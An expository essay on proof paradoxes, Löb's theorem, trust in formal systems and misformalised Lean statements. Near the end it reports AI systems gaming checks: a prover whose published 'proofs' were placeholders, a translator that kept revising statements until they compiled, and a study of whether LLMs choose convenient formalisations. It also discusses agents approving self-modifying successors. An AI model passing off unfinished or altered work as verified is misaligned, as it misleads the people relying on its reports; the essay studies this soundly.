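T(x) = true if π(T, x) = false, and T(x) = false if π(T, x) = true.

In other words, T holds of x exactly when x is not a proof that T holds of everything. Because T appears on both sides of this equation, we have to show that such a T exists.

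For any property y, let h(y) be the property of not being a proof that y holds of everything. Define a function W by W(z) = h(z(z)). Applying W to itself gives W(W) = h(W(W)). So if T is W(W), then T = h(T). The construction requires applying a function to itself, which Goodman's theory allows.

The derivation below follows a simplified version by Dean and Kurokawa, with small changes of notation.

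1. T(x) is true if π(T, x) is false, and false if π(T, x) is true. (Choice of T.)
2. Suppose that π(T, x) = true.
3. Then T holds of everything, so T(x) = true. (**Explicit reflection**, with the variable x as the proof.)
4. But lines 1 and 2 give T(x) = false. The supposition therefore leads to true = false.
5. So π(T, x) = false. (**Decidability**: π must return true or false, and line 4 excludes true.)
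6. So T(x) = true, by lines 1 and 5. Nothing in the argument depends on which x we chose.
7. So there is a construction c with π(T, c) = true. (**Internalisation**, applied to line 6.)
8. But π(T, c) = false. (Line 5, with c in place of x.)
9. Therefore true = false.

Once the theory contains true = false, it contains every equation, so it is useless. Neither Kreisel nor Goodman adopted this version of the theory. Kreisel had warned in 1962 that a careless formulation might be inconsistent, and Goodman presented the paradox before introducing a theory designed to avoid it.

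Line 5 may suggest that decidability is to blame. But Dean and Kurokawa point out that the step follows anyway in intuitionistic logic, which has the law

(B → ¬B) → ¬B.

Here "→" means "if … then" and "¬" means "not". Let B be the statement that x is a proof that T holds of everything. Lines 2 to 4 show that B implies not B, which gives a method for turning any proof of B into a proof of not B, and so into a contradiction. By the BHK clause, this method is itself a proof of not B. This gives line 5 without assuming that B is either true or false.

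Goodman's theory needs a separate rule only because it has no logical words and allows some expressions to have no value. The paradox therefore does not refute recognisability, the assumption that people can always tell whether something is a proof. Without it, the other assumptions would still lead to a contradiction, as long as we reasoned intuitionistically about the proof relation.

### Restrictions on self-reference

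Kreisel's own theories do not contain T. In 1962 he allowed new functions to be defined only from expressions that the axioms guarantee to be true or false. In 1965 he gave each function a type, which fixes the kind of object it applies to. A function can't belong to the kind of object it applies to, so W(W) is no longer allowed. Russell responded to the paradoxes of set theory in a similar way.

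One argument for the restriction is that no proof in ordinary propositional logic corresponds to a function applied to itself. However, the BHK clauses do not mention types. Martin-Löf thinks types are implicit in them, since every function must have a type as its domain, but Dean and Kurokawa see nothing that forces us to accept this. A typed theory also cannot define the natural numbers as Goodman did, because his definition uses the same kind of self-application that produces T. Nor does the restriction deal with Montague's paradox, where self-reference comes from arithmetic. A typed theory with enough arithmetic and a predicate P that applies to sentences coded as numbers can still construct D.

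Goodman kept self-application and divided constructions into levels. The bottom level includes the natural numbers and basic rules for computing. Each higher level contains everything in the level below and all proofs about the objects there. He compared this to set theory, where one may form a set only from objects one already has. The proof operator now takes a level as a third input. For level n, there is therefore a property Tₙ that holds of x when x is not a level-n proof that Tₙ holds of everything at that level. The derivation still reaches line 6, but the proof c that internalisation supplies belongs to level n + 1. Tₙ is only about proofs at level n, so there is no contradiction.

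This works, and Goodman gave a long proof that his theory is consistent. But the theory requires many new basic notions and axioms, and Heyting's explanations contain nothing like levels. To avoid the circularity in implication, Goodman also had to assume that if a statement about objects up to level n has a proof at all, it has one at level n + 1. Van Atten calls this a very strong hypothesis. For an intuitionist, it means there is a method for turning any proof of the statement, whatever its level, into one at level n + 1.

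Goodman admitted another difficulty in 1973, writing that the rule leading from each level to the next is "not a rule which we can understand". If we did understand it, we could survey all the levels at once and the paradoxes would return. The admission is awkward because this rule is the central idea of a theory that is supposed to explain what proofs are.

Later writers have looked for less artificial ways of arranging proofs in stages. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) attributes the difficulty of formalising the BHK clauses to their use of a series of metalanguages, languages for talking about other languages. Van Atten finds a solution to the circularity in Brouwer's writings. At any stage, mathematicians have only some of the proofs of A, and a proof of "if A then B" is a recipe that works on those and will work in the same way on new ones as they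 appear. Similarly, a program that counts the items in a list works for any kind of item, including kinds nobody has defined yet. In van Atten's reconstruction, a function never belongs to its own domain, which would also rule out W(W).

### Objections to decidability and to the second clause

Beeson found a contradiction in a similar theory and concluded that the proof relation is not decidable. If π(T, x) has no value, the step from line 4 to line 5 is blocked. But this gives up recognisability, which was the reason for having the theory. Beeson also has to avoid reasoning about the proof relation in ordinary intuitionistic logic, since the law (B → ¬B) → ¬B would allow that step again. He also kept the second clause in his theory, although he had criticised it. Sundholm finds this poorly motivated, because Kreisel introduced the clause to secure decidability.

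Weinstein blamed the second clause, which makes the explanation of "if A then B" refer to a proof about proofs. He thought this "self-reflexivity" led to the paradox. Goodman had said something similar about implication.

Dean and Kurokawa reply that the derivation never uses the second clause. The theory has no symbol for implication, and the clause is only one possible way of using π to define a proof of an implication. Similarly, a set theorist can choose to represent numbers by certain sets, but that choice would not be the cause of a contradiction in set theory.

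They also distinguish three things that "self-reflexive" could mean. A theory might contain proofs about proofs, a proof whose conclusion is about that proof itself, or a statement that refers to itself. The second clause needs only proofs about proofs, which are harmless by themselves. Arithmetic can prove, for instance, that a certain number codes a derivation of the statement that another number codes a derivation of A. The paradox depends on a statement that refers to itself. This seems to answer Weinstein decisively. If we drop the second clause, we lose Kreisel's way of making implication decidable, and the contradiction remains.

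The clause still has supporters. *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025) treats it as necessary for the BHK clauses to make sense, but notes that Martin-Löf emphasised that the principle fails in his type theory.

### A proof that all proofs are reliable

Dean and Kurokawa themselves attribute the contradiction to a conflict between reflection and internalisation. To show where the two conflict, they use Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs and an extension by Melvin Fitting that can express statements about all proofs.

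Internalisation in Goodman's theory only provides a name, c, for a proof, whereas a name in the Logic of Proofs shows how the proof was put together. For example, if t is a proof of "if A then B" and s is a proof of A, then t·s is a proof of B. Going through a derivation line by line, one can build a proof of its conclusion, so internalisation becomes a theorem instead of an assumption. Fitting's extension needs one more rule, for "all". If r(x) is a proof of B(x), where x stands for any proof, the rule forms a single proof, (r∀x), of the statement that B(x) holds for all x.

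Lines 1 to 6 of the paradox use reflection, so a proof that records them must contain a proof of reflection. Dean and Kurokawa show how to construct one.

1. If x : A, then A. (Explicit reflection, with a variable.)
2. r(x) : (if x : A, then A). (Line 1 is an axiom, and each axiom has a proof.)
3. (r∀x) : (for all x, if x : A, then A). (Fitting's rule for "all".)
4. q : (if the statement proved in line 3 holds, then if there is any proof of A, A holds). (This is an axiom of ordinary logic, so it has a proof.)
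5. q·(r∀x) : (if there is any proof of A, then A).

Line 5 is much stronger than line 1. It provides a single proof that every proof of A is reliable, including any proof we build from it. If A is a contradiction, line 3 gives a proof that nothing proves a contradiction, which amounts to a proof, in three lines from the theory's axioms, that the theory is consistent. Gödel noticed this in a lecture in 1938. Dean and Kurokawa think such a proof seems too easy, and they are most suspicious of the rule used in line 3. To justify saying that one argument covers all proofs, we would need to know what proofs there are, and we have no independent way of telling whether a theory has described them correctly.

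*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) finds something similar in the Knower Paradox, a related puzzle about knowledge instead of proof. There the contradiction arises only if we assume both that whatever the knower knows is true and that the knower knows this. Some presentations hide the second assumption in a general rule that the knower knows whatever the theory establishes. This rule is the counterpart of internalisation.

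If this diagnosis is correct, the natural repair is to limit internalisation, for instance by dropping the rule for "all". In 2016 Dean and Kurokawa had not yet shown that a theory limited in this way is consistent, or that it can still account for intuitionistic logic. The repair also raises a philosophical problem. Lines 1 to 6 of the Kreisel-Goodman derivation look like a good argument that T(x) is true for every x. If internalisation does not apply to that argument, we have established something without having a proof of it in the theory's sense. Someone who holds that truth is the existence of a proof can hardly accept this. They could say that the argument is a kind of proof that the original theory did not cover, but that brings back something like Goodman's levels.

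Kurokawa proposed a different repair in 2015, dropping explicit reflection but keeping internalisation. Goodman's account of intuitionistic logic would lose nothing, because it never uses reflection. Kurokawa outlined a consistency proof for the resulting theory but said that it still had gaps. Kreisel had also left explicit reflection out of his official theory, because he found it "troublesome for the consistency proof". But reflection is the principle that takes us from having a proof to believing its conclusion. A theory without it can specify which constructions are proofs of A, but concluding that A is true requires a principle from outside the theory.

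The self-reference may be part of a wider pattern. In *Natural constructive proofs of A via A → B, proof paradoxes, and impredicativity*, Van Atten relates paradoxes about proof to Kreisel's remark on proofs of A that go through "if A then B", and to William Lawvere's general theorem about when functions have fixed points. In T = h(T), T is a fixed point of h.

### Consequences for checked derivations

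In Peano arithmetic, explicit reflection leads to no contradiction for any particular derivation. For each number n, the system can derive "if n codes a derivation of A, then A", because it can derive A if n does code such a derivation, and can derive that n does not if it doesn't. The contradiction arises only when x stands for any proof and the theory's reasoning about all proofs counts as one more proof. The paradox does not show that a correctly checked derivation may have a false conclusion.

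The paradox also shows that Kreisel's comparison with the checking of formal derivations can mislead. A formal system can be sound even if the argument for its soundness is not among its derivations. An unrestricted notion of proof has to include that argument. If self-reference is available, such a notion can't satisfy both reflection and internalisation, whether or not it is decidable.

Dummett's position can survive this with some changes. He could say that we recognise each proof when we see it, and that whatever it proves is true, but that reasoning about any given collection of proofs can produce proofs outside the collection. This fits his view that the grounds for asserting mathematical statements are indefinitely extensible. But then no single predicate would apply to all and only the proofs. The claim that A is true if there is a proof of A would also become harder to understand,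 because "there is a proof" would no longer refer to a fixed range of things.

The paradox gives no new reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has accepted, because Lean's kernel checks derivations in one system. It does mean that we cannot settle every doubt about the reliability of proofs by proving that all proofs are reliable.

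## Where the belief that a formal system is sound comes from

Suppose a checker has correctly accepted a derivation of A in a formal system T. We can conclude from this that A is true only if we also believe that T is sound. For any particular derivation, T can prove that the conclusion holds, and the same checker can confirm that proof, but this doesn't help anyone who doubts T. T cannot prove its own soundness, which covers all derivations at once, unless it is inconsistent.

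### One derivation at a time

Let T be any formal system that contains basic arithmetic, with a code number assigned to every finite list of formulas. Explicit reflection for n is the statement "if n codes a derivation of A in T, then A". Like Peano arithmetic, T derives this statement for each n and A, because T derives A if n codes such a derivation, and otherwise derives that n does not. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this first.

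Neither case depends on whether T's axioms are true. If someone adds the false axiom "5 is even" to arithmetic, the new system derives "if n codes a derivation of '5 is even', then 5 is even" for every n, because it already derives that 5 is even. When n does code a derivation of A, T derives the conditional from A itself, so the conditional gives us no independent reason to trust the derivation of A that we wanted to assess.

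### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

□A means "some number codes a derivation of A in T", and general reflection for A is the statement □A → A. For each number n, T derives explicit reflection, the statement that if n codes a derivation of A, then A. But a derivation is finite, so it cannot combine these infinitely many results into general reflection. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T derives □A → A only if it derives A itself, in which case the conditional is trivial.

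His proof uses three facts about T. All three hold for Peano arithmetic and stronger systems, but Grobner (2026) points out in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the third fails for some very weak systems.

- **D1.** If T derives A, then T derives □A. (The derivation has a code number, and T can check it.)
- **D2.** T derives □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (As the lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* explain, one joins the two derivations and adds B at the end by modus ponens.)
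- **D3.** T derives □A → □□A. (T can carry out the reasoning behind D1. Proving this in detail is laborious.)

Now suppose that T derives □A → A. Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. T then derives each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A). (Choice of L.)
2. □(L → (□L → A)). (D1, from line 1.)
3. □L → □(□L → A). (D2, from line 2.)
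4. □L → (□□L → □A). (D2, from line 3.)
5. □L → □□L. (D3.)
6. □L → □A. (Lines 4 and 5.)
7. □L → A. (Line 6 and the supposition.)
8. L. (Line 7 and the choice of L.)
9. □L. (D1, from line 8.)
10. A. (Lines 7 and 9.)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem, although Gödel had proved it in another way in 1931. The statement that T is consistent is ¬□(0 = 1), which T proves equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, general reflection for "0 = 1". If T derives this, then by Löb's theorem T derives 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So a consistent T cannot derive its own consistency, let alone general reflection for every sentence.

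A derivation of T's consistency in T would give little reason to trust T, since an inconsistent system derives every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem did more to undermine David Hilbert's hope of justifying strong systems by weaker and safer ones, because if T cannot derive its own consistency, no part of T can derive T's consistency either.

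### A consistent system with a false theorem

Let PA be Peano arithmetic, and let N be PA with one more axiom, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is N, because a contradiction in N would let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Derivations in N are as easy to check as those in PA, because the checker only needs one more axiom on its list.

But if PA is consistent, N's new axiom, that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, is false. N also derives, for each particular number, that it does not code such a derivation. No finite derivation from these results and the axiom reaches a contradiction. Grobner describes a structure in which the axiom and all these results hold. Besides the ordinary numbers, it contains "non-standard" elements that come after all of them. One of these elements satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1",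 but it doesn't correspond to any list of formulas that somebody could write down.

The mistake could have practical consequences. Suppose a program searches all derivations in PA and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. It can be derived in N that the program will stop, and a faultless checker will confirm the derivation, but anyone who believes the result and waits for the program to stop will wait forever.

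N is reliable about some other statements, however. Suppose F is a property that can be checked by calculation, and N derives that every number has it. If 17 lacked F, N could also derive that by doing the calculation, and so would be inconsistent. Artemov (2026) uses this argument for PA in *Provability of Consistency*. A derivation of Goldbach's conjecture in N would therefore establish the conjecture for anyone who believes that PA is consistent. But consistency is not enough to justify trusting a derivation that some number has a decidable property, as the example of the program shows, so how much we have to believe about a system depends on the kind of sentence it has derived.

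### Proving soundness in a stronger system

One way to justify PA is to prove it sound in another system. In Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics, we can define truth for arithmetical sentences, then prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. But we cannot prove ZF's soundness within ZF, so justifying ZF the same way requires a still stronger system, and so on.

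Such a proof can only pass on confidence someone already has in the stronger system. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) gives the example of Ernst Zermelo's early set theory, which lacks the axiom of replacement. Set theory with replacement proves the older theory consistent. But if replacement is less certain than the older theory, the proof cannot make anyone certain of its conclusion.

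Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent is a partial exception. Gentzen used very weak methods, plus induction along an ordering much longer than the ordinary sequence of numbers. PA can derive the induction he needed up to any particular earlier point in that ordering, but not for the whole of it. His system does not extend PA, however, because it uses induction only for simple properties. The proof would give a reason to believe that PA is consistent to someone who found long inductions about simple properties more evident than ordinary induction about complicated ones, but probably few people do.

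The regress also extends to stronger systems. Someone who trusts a system T can keep adding statements of soundness, even beyond all finite stages, just as one can keep adding Gödel's unprovable sentences. Alan Turing studied such progressions in the 1930s. Panigrahy (2018), in *Can we know the Whole Truth?*, explains the first step with a program V that checks proofs that other programs always stop. A second program, P, takes as input a program and a claimed proof that it always stops. If V accepts the proof, P runs the program on that same input and returns the opposite answer. Otherwise P returns 0. If V never accepts a false claim, P always stops. But V cannot accept a proof of this, because P, given itself and that proof as input, would have to return the opposite of its own answer. Anyone who trusts V can therefore write a better checker, which also accepts P. This improvement relies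 on trust in V, so it cannot justify that trust.

### The implicit commitment thesis

Since Solomon Feferman's 1962 work on Turing's progressions, many logicians have thought that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness. It does seem odd to believe the axioms of PA while doubting that PA is consistent. The philosopher Walter Dean (2015) used the name "implicit commitment thesis" for the view that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is committed to further statements that do not follow from them, such as general reflection for the theory.

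The simplest argument for the thesis is that if the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, then everything derivable is true. Brauer objects that this argument needs a theory of truth. The commitment then comes from accepting the axioms and the theory of truth together, so we would have to ask what justifies that theory.

In *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai start instead from two principles about commitment. The first is, roughly, that if a weak theory can verify that two lists of axioms are equivalent, both lists carry the same commitments. The second is that anyone who accepts a list of axioms is committed to the statement that everything on it holds. Any list can be rewritten so that all its theorems appear on the new list in a slightly disguised form. Accepting the original list therefore commits one to the statement that all its theorems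 hold. The result is uniform reflection, a form of general reflection that also covers formulas with variables. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), one can interpret either principle by itself so that it adds nothing to the original theory, and the extra strength comes from combining them.

Brauer's own argument is about certainty, and its conclusion is that if we have no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of T, we have none to doubt □A → A. If we did have a mathematical reason to doubt □A → A, there would be a plausible situation in which T derives A but A is false. Since A follows from the axioms, some axiom would also be false in that situation, which would give us a reason to doubt the axioms. The argument requires the believer to grasp a particular description of the axioms, because nobody can survey an infinite set of sentences directly. Brauer's example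 of a theory beyond mathematical doubt is Robinson arithmetic, which is very weak.

He does not think this argument extends to theories that we are merely justified in believing. If it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. But Frege was plausibly justified in believing his axioms before Russell found the contradiction.

Dean's main objection is that some respectable views about mathematics support one theory and nothing stronger. William Tait identifies finitism, which avoids reasoning about completed infinite collections, with a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures what we can see to be true from our understanding of numbers alone. General reflection goes beyond each of these theories, so someone who holds either view would have no justification for accepting it. Dean adds that reflection for a theory is generally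 equivalent to a strong form of induction, like the one Gentzen used, and it seems implausible that everyone who accepts the theory already accepts that induction.

Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, because the finitist cannot recognise any description of the whole of primitive recursive arithmetic as a list of things he accepts. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in its most general form, but thinks a slightly weaker version survives.

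Even if Dean is right, a position like Isaacson's works only for people who follow derivations themselves. They reach A by going through the steps, and need no principle about derivations in general. Most people who rely on proof checkers have only heard that a checker accepted some derivation of A. They know □A, and need general reflection to infer A.

The thesis also gives us a good reason to reject N. N derives that PA is inconsistent, and every derivation in PA is also a derivation in N, so N derives that N is inconsistent. Someone who accepts N and is thereby committed to its consistency therefore has contradictory commitments. But some unsound theories don't lead to such a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, PA with the added axiom "ZF is inconsistent" is unsound, yet adding general reflection for this theory produces no contradiction, because otherwise ZF could derive its own consistency.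 The thesis therefore describes what else we must accept if we accept a theory, without settling whether we should accept it.

### Entitlement and long use

We might be entitled to believe that a theory is sound without having an argument that it is. Brauer describes a version of this view that draws on Burge and Wright. On this version, anyone doing mathematics has to presuppose that the theory they are using is consistent, and a person may accept the presuppositions of a reasonable project unless there is a reason not to. Leon Horsten, partly in work with Graham Leigh, holds that we are entitled in this way to reflection principles for the theories we accept.

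This avoids the regress, but gives weaker support than a justification would. Frege had the same entitlement until Russell's letter showed that his system was inconsistent. A purely practical version of the argument, that reasoning in an inconsistent theory would be pointless because everything follows from a contradiction, is weaker still. Brauer points out that such a theory might work perfectly well in practice if the shortest derivation of a contradiction were too long for anyone to carry out.

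Experience also supports the belief that PA is sound. Mathematicians have used PA since the late nineteenth century without finding a contradiction. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that he had found one, but Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently discovered a mistake in his argument, and he withdrew it. This record is good evidence that PA has no short contradictions that mathematicians would come across. Nelson continued to regard its consistency as an open problem.

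But if PA is consistent, people could use N for just as long without finding a contradiction. Long use therefore supports consistency more directly than soundness. We also prefer PA to N because PA's axioms seem true of the numbers we count with, while nobody has any reason to believe N's additional axiom. These reasons depend on understanding the axioms, which is what Martin-Löf meant by saying that insight into the rules comes before any formal result about them.

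### Dummett on circular justifications

Like the argument for or-elimination, the soundness proof for modus ponens uses the rule it is meant to justify. Suppose A and "if A then B" are both true. Given what "if" means, if A is true then B is true. A is true, so B is true. The last step uses modus ponens, so the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts that rule.

In his 1973 lecture "The Justification of Deduction", Dummett answered that an argument can serve to explain as well as to persuade. To persuade someone of a conclusion, we need premises that they can accept before they accept the conclusion. To explain something we already believe, we may start from premises that we accept partly because they explain it. For example, we might explain why the streets are wet by saying that it rained, even if the wet streets are our only evidence of rain. A soundness proof can likewise explain to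 someone who already reasons by modus ponens how the rule depends on the meaning of "if".

The philosopher Susan Haack objected in 1976 that the same kind of argument can justify bad rules. One example is the invalid rule that lets us infer A from "if A then B" and B. Suppose both premises are true. Given what "if" means, if A is true then B is true. B is true, so by the rule itself A is true. Dummett can reply that an explanation must explain a fact, and it is not a fact that this rule is valid. That is a fair defence of his claim about explanation, but we then need some other way to find out which rules are valid.

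Dummett later tried to avoid the circle. He took the rules for introducing a logical word as fixing its meaning, and used those rules to justify others. For instance, the standard way to establish "A and B" is to establish A and B separately, so any such argument for "A and B" already contains an argument for B. This justifies the step from "A and B" to B.

However, the method also approves some invalid steps. If A and B are unrelated simple sentences and no further rules govern them, the only standard way of arguing from A to B is to assume B as well. So whenever there is a standard argument for "if A then B", there is already one for B, and the method approves the invalid step from "if A then B" to B. *On Dummett's Pragmatist Justification Procedure* (Oliveira, 2017) adapts Dummett's alternative method, which starts from the rules for drawing consequences, and proves that every argument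 it justifies has a derivation in intuitionistic propositional logic. This improves on the first method, but it covers only words like "and", "or" and "if". It doesn't justify PA's axioms, including the induction axioms that give PA most of its strength.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is expressed differently. Gödel's theorem concerns a single sentence, "for every x, x does not code a derivation of 0 = 1". This sentence can fail in structures with non-standard elements, even though no such element codes an actual derivation. Artemov argues that Hilbert instead treated consistency as a series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1". Proving the series requires a method that produces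 a proof of C(n) for each n, and a proof that the method always works. Artemov calls the two together a selector proof.

His method works as follows.

1. Take any derivation D in PA and find how complex its most complex formula is.
2. Write down a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. PA has such a definition for each level of complexity, although no single definition covers them all.
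3. Show that each axiom in D is true by this definition and that each rule preserves truth, so every line of D is true.
4. Since "0 = 1" is not true by the definition, it does not occur in D.

PA proves that, for every x, this method yields a derivation of C(x) in PA. Artemov concludes that the unprovability of consistency is a dogma we should give up. Grobner extends the result to ZF and many other theories.

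A much simpler method also produces derivations of C(n). We check whether n codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If it does not, we write out the calculation as a derivation of C(n). If it does, we derive C(n) from 0 = 1, since everything follows from a contradiction. Richard Kimberly Heck showed in 2019 that a fairly weak theory can prove that each C(n) has a derivation, even when the system in question is PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that this was not the notion of consistency he was proposing. He requires the method to come from a meaningful mathematical proof that D contains no contradiction, which excludes the simpler method.

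This requirement is reasonable, but it means that the assurance doesn't come from the formal result. Gadsby shows that a theory T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T derives "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, the derived statement is the trivial "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Artemov's informal argument does more, but it uses the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas of any complexity, so someone who doubts those axioms has the same reason to doubt the argument.

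Even a good selector proof of consistency would not be enough to show that a system is sound. Artemov's method also works for N, because N can derive that its extra axiom is true under the relevant definition. N therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also derives the sentence "N is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent. Artemov has shown that whether a system can prove its own consistency depends on what counts as proving it, but he has not given a new reason to believe that PA is sound.

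### Agents that must trust their successors

Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, thinks that Gödel's theorem reveals a limit on self-reflection, though others often use it to argue that people can do something machines cannot. If a computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully understand how that computer works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found a similar limit for artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

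Suppose an agent takes an action only after deriving in T that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to build a successor, perhaps a faster one, that follows the same rule and also uses T. It must first derive that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. Let b be an action the successor takes, and let G be the statement that b serves the goal. Because the successor acts only after finding a derivation, the agent can derive □G, the statement that T derives G. To reach G, it also needs □G → G. By Löb's theorem, T derives this only if T already derives G. So the agent would have to derive in advance that each of the successor's actions serves the goal, and then it would hardly need a successor.

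The agent cannot solve the problem by adding general reflection for its own system as an axiom. If the axiom also covers derivations that use it, the new system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The known workarounds all have drawbacks.

- **Check each derivation.** The successor could hand over its derivation before acting. The original agent could then go through the derivation and reach G itself, without general reflection. This is how proof checkers deal with untrusted search programs, but the successor can never act without supervision.
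- **Give the successor a weaker system.** If the agent's system derives that the successor's weaker system is sound, the agent can approve it. Each generation then has to use a weaker system than the one before. If the first agent starts with PA plus ten layers of reflection, the layers run out after ten generations.
- **Use an endless sequence of systems.** Benja Fallenstein constructed a sequence of systems that each prove the next one sound, without ever running out. But the argument that all of them are sound assumes that ZF is consistent, so the designer has to take this on trust.
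- **Leave the number of layers unspecified.** Herreshoff proposed a system with a symbol for an unknown number, which goes down by one each time an agent relies on a successor's derivation. Every generation can then use the same system. But the agents can only pursue goals that still make sense when the number goes down, such as avoiding a disaster for that many steps.
- **Use probabilities.** Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly, though not perfectly. But no computer can calculate the probabilities in their construction. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later found a method that a computer can follow and that learns to trust its own future judgements, but it is far too slow to use, and its main guarantees hold only in the long run.

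Artemov's result does not remove this barrier, although he says it removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. As Gadsby notes, T can derive that, for every x, T derives "if x codes a derivation of G, then G". The agent therefore knows that it could justify each of the successor's derivations after seeing it. But to approve the successor beforehand, the agent has to get from "T derives this for every x" to "this holds for every x", and that step again requires assuming that T is sound.

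## Whether the statement checked is the statement meant

Someone who trusts both the checker and the formal system can conclude that a formal sentence is true when the checker accepts its derivation. Whether this answers their original question depends on what the sentence means. A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author or reader thinks it means, and even a faultless checker will accept a correct proof of such a statement.

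A checker takes only a derivation and a formal sentence as input, so its result does not depend on how a reader understands the sentence. This was also true of the two readings of "even" in the toy system.

We could give the proof checker the intended claim as a third input. If we write the claim as another formal sentence, a program can check a proof that the two sentences are equivalent, but we then have to ask whether the new sentence means what we intended. If we write it in English, we can still build a program that always outputs yes or no, and so computes some decidable predicate. But to show that it is the right predicate, we would need an exact definition of when an English sentence and a formal sentence mean the same thing, and nobody has one.

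### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* start from the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every natural number p, if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd". Lean accepts a one-line proof, because 4 is not prime, so no number meets both conditions. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The early Isabelle version of quadratic reciprocity was also vacuously true. Trying to prove the opposite conclusion from the same conditions can expose the problem, since in this case "p is even" can be proved too.

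People make the same mistake by accident in less obvious forms. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, most of them research problems. One contributor had to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean takes the coefficient of x² in 1 + x to be 0, which is even, and does the same for every power above a polynomial's highest. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuous.

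Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Division in Lean has to return a value for every input, so x/0 is defined as 0. As a result, "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is provable in Lean (take x = 0), although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. Similarly, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions do not cause contradictions, because Lean's theorems about division require a nonzero divisor wherever they need one. But a translator who forgets that requirement may state a different theorem from the one intended.

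### How often formal statements go wrong

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the published proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, of school and competition problems from the miniF2F set. They rechecked 635 proofs with Lean's kernel and listed the axioms behind each one. No proof had a missing step. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed the strictest version of the check, and the other eleven relied on compiled code. But they scored the formal statement as a mismatch with the original problem for 15.2% of DeepSeek's proofs on the test half of miniF2F.

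That figure is an estimate, because the score comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are. The figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgements in another project, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different statements. The audit also found that the published "proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the problem statements with placeholders where the proofs should be.

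Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with mechanical confirmation of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. The total number of warnings does not give an error rate, because some are false alarms and many problems appear in several versions.

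Such faults can make test scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another problem set, correcting statements that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores.

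Human readers provide more direct evidence. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could lead someone to think that a system had solved a problem when it had not. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean statements faithful. Six of the other twelve did not compile, so Lean would have rejected them.

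*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Unfaithful translations were about eleven times as common among the incorrect steps, which are the ones a check is supposed to find. In twelve cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the resulting Lean statement would not compile. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which also corrected the student's mistake.

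An AI system could also choose a convenient translation on purpose. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that the models did it systematically when they wrote the statement and the proof together.

### Erdős problems solved in an unintended reading

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how, in December 2025, they gave an AI agent the 700 problems that the site listed as open. The agent wrote its answers in ordinary prose. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of the most promising answers. They found that 137 were wrong and 63 were correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

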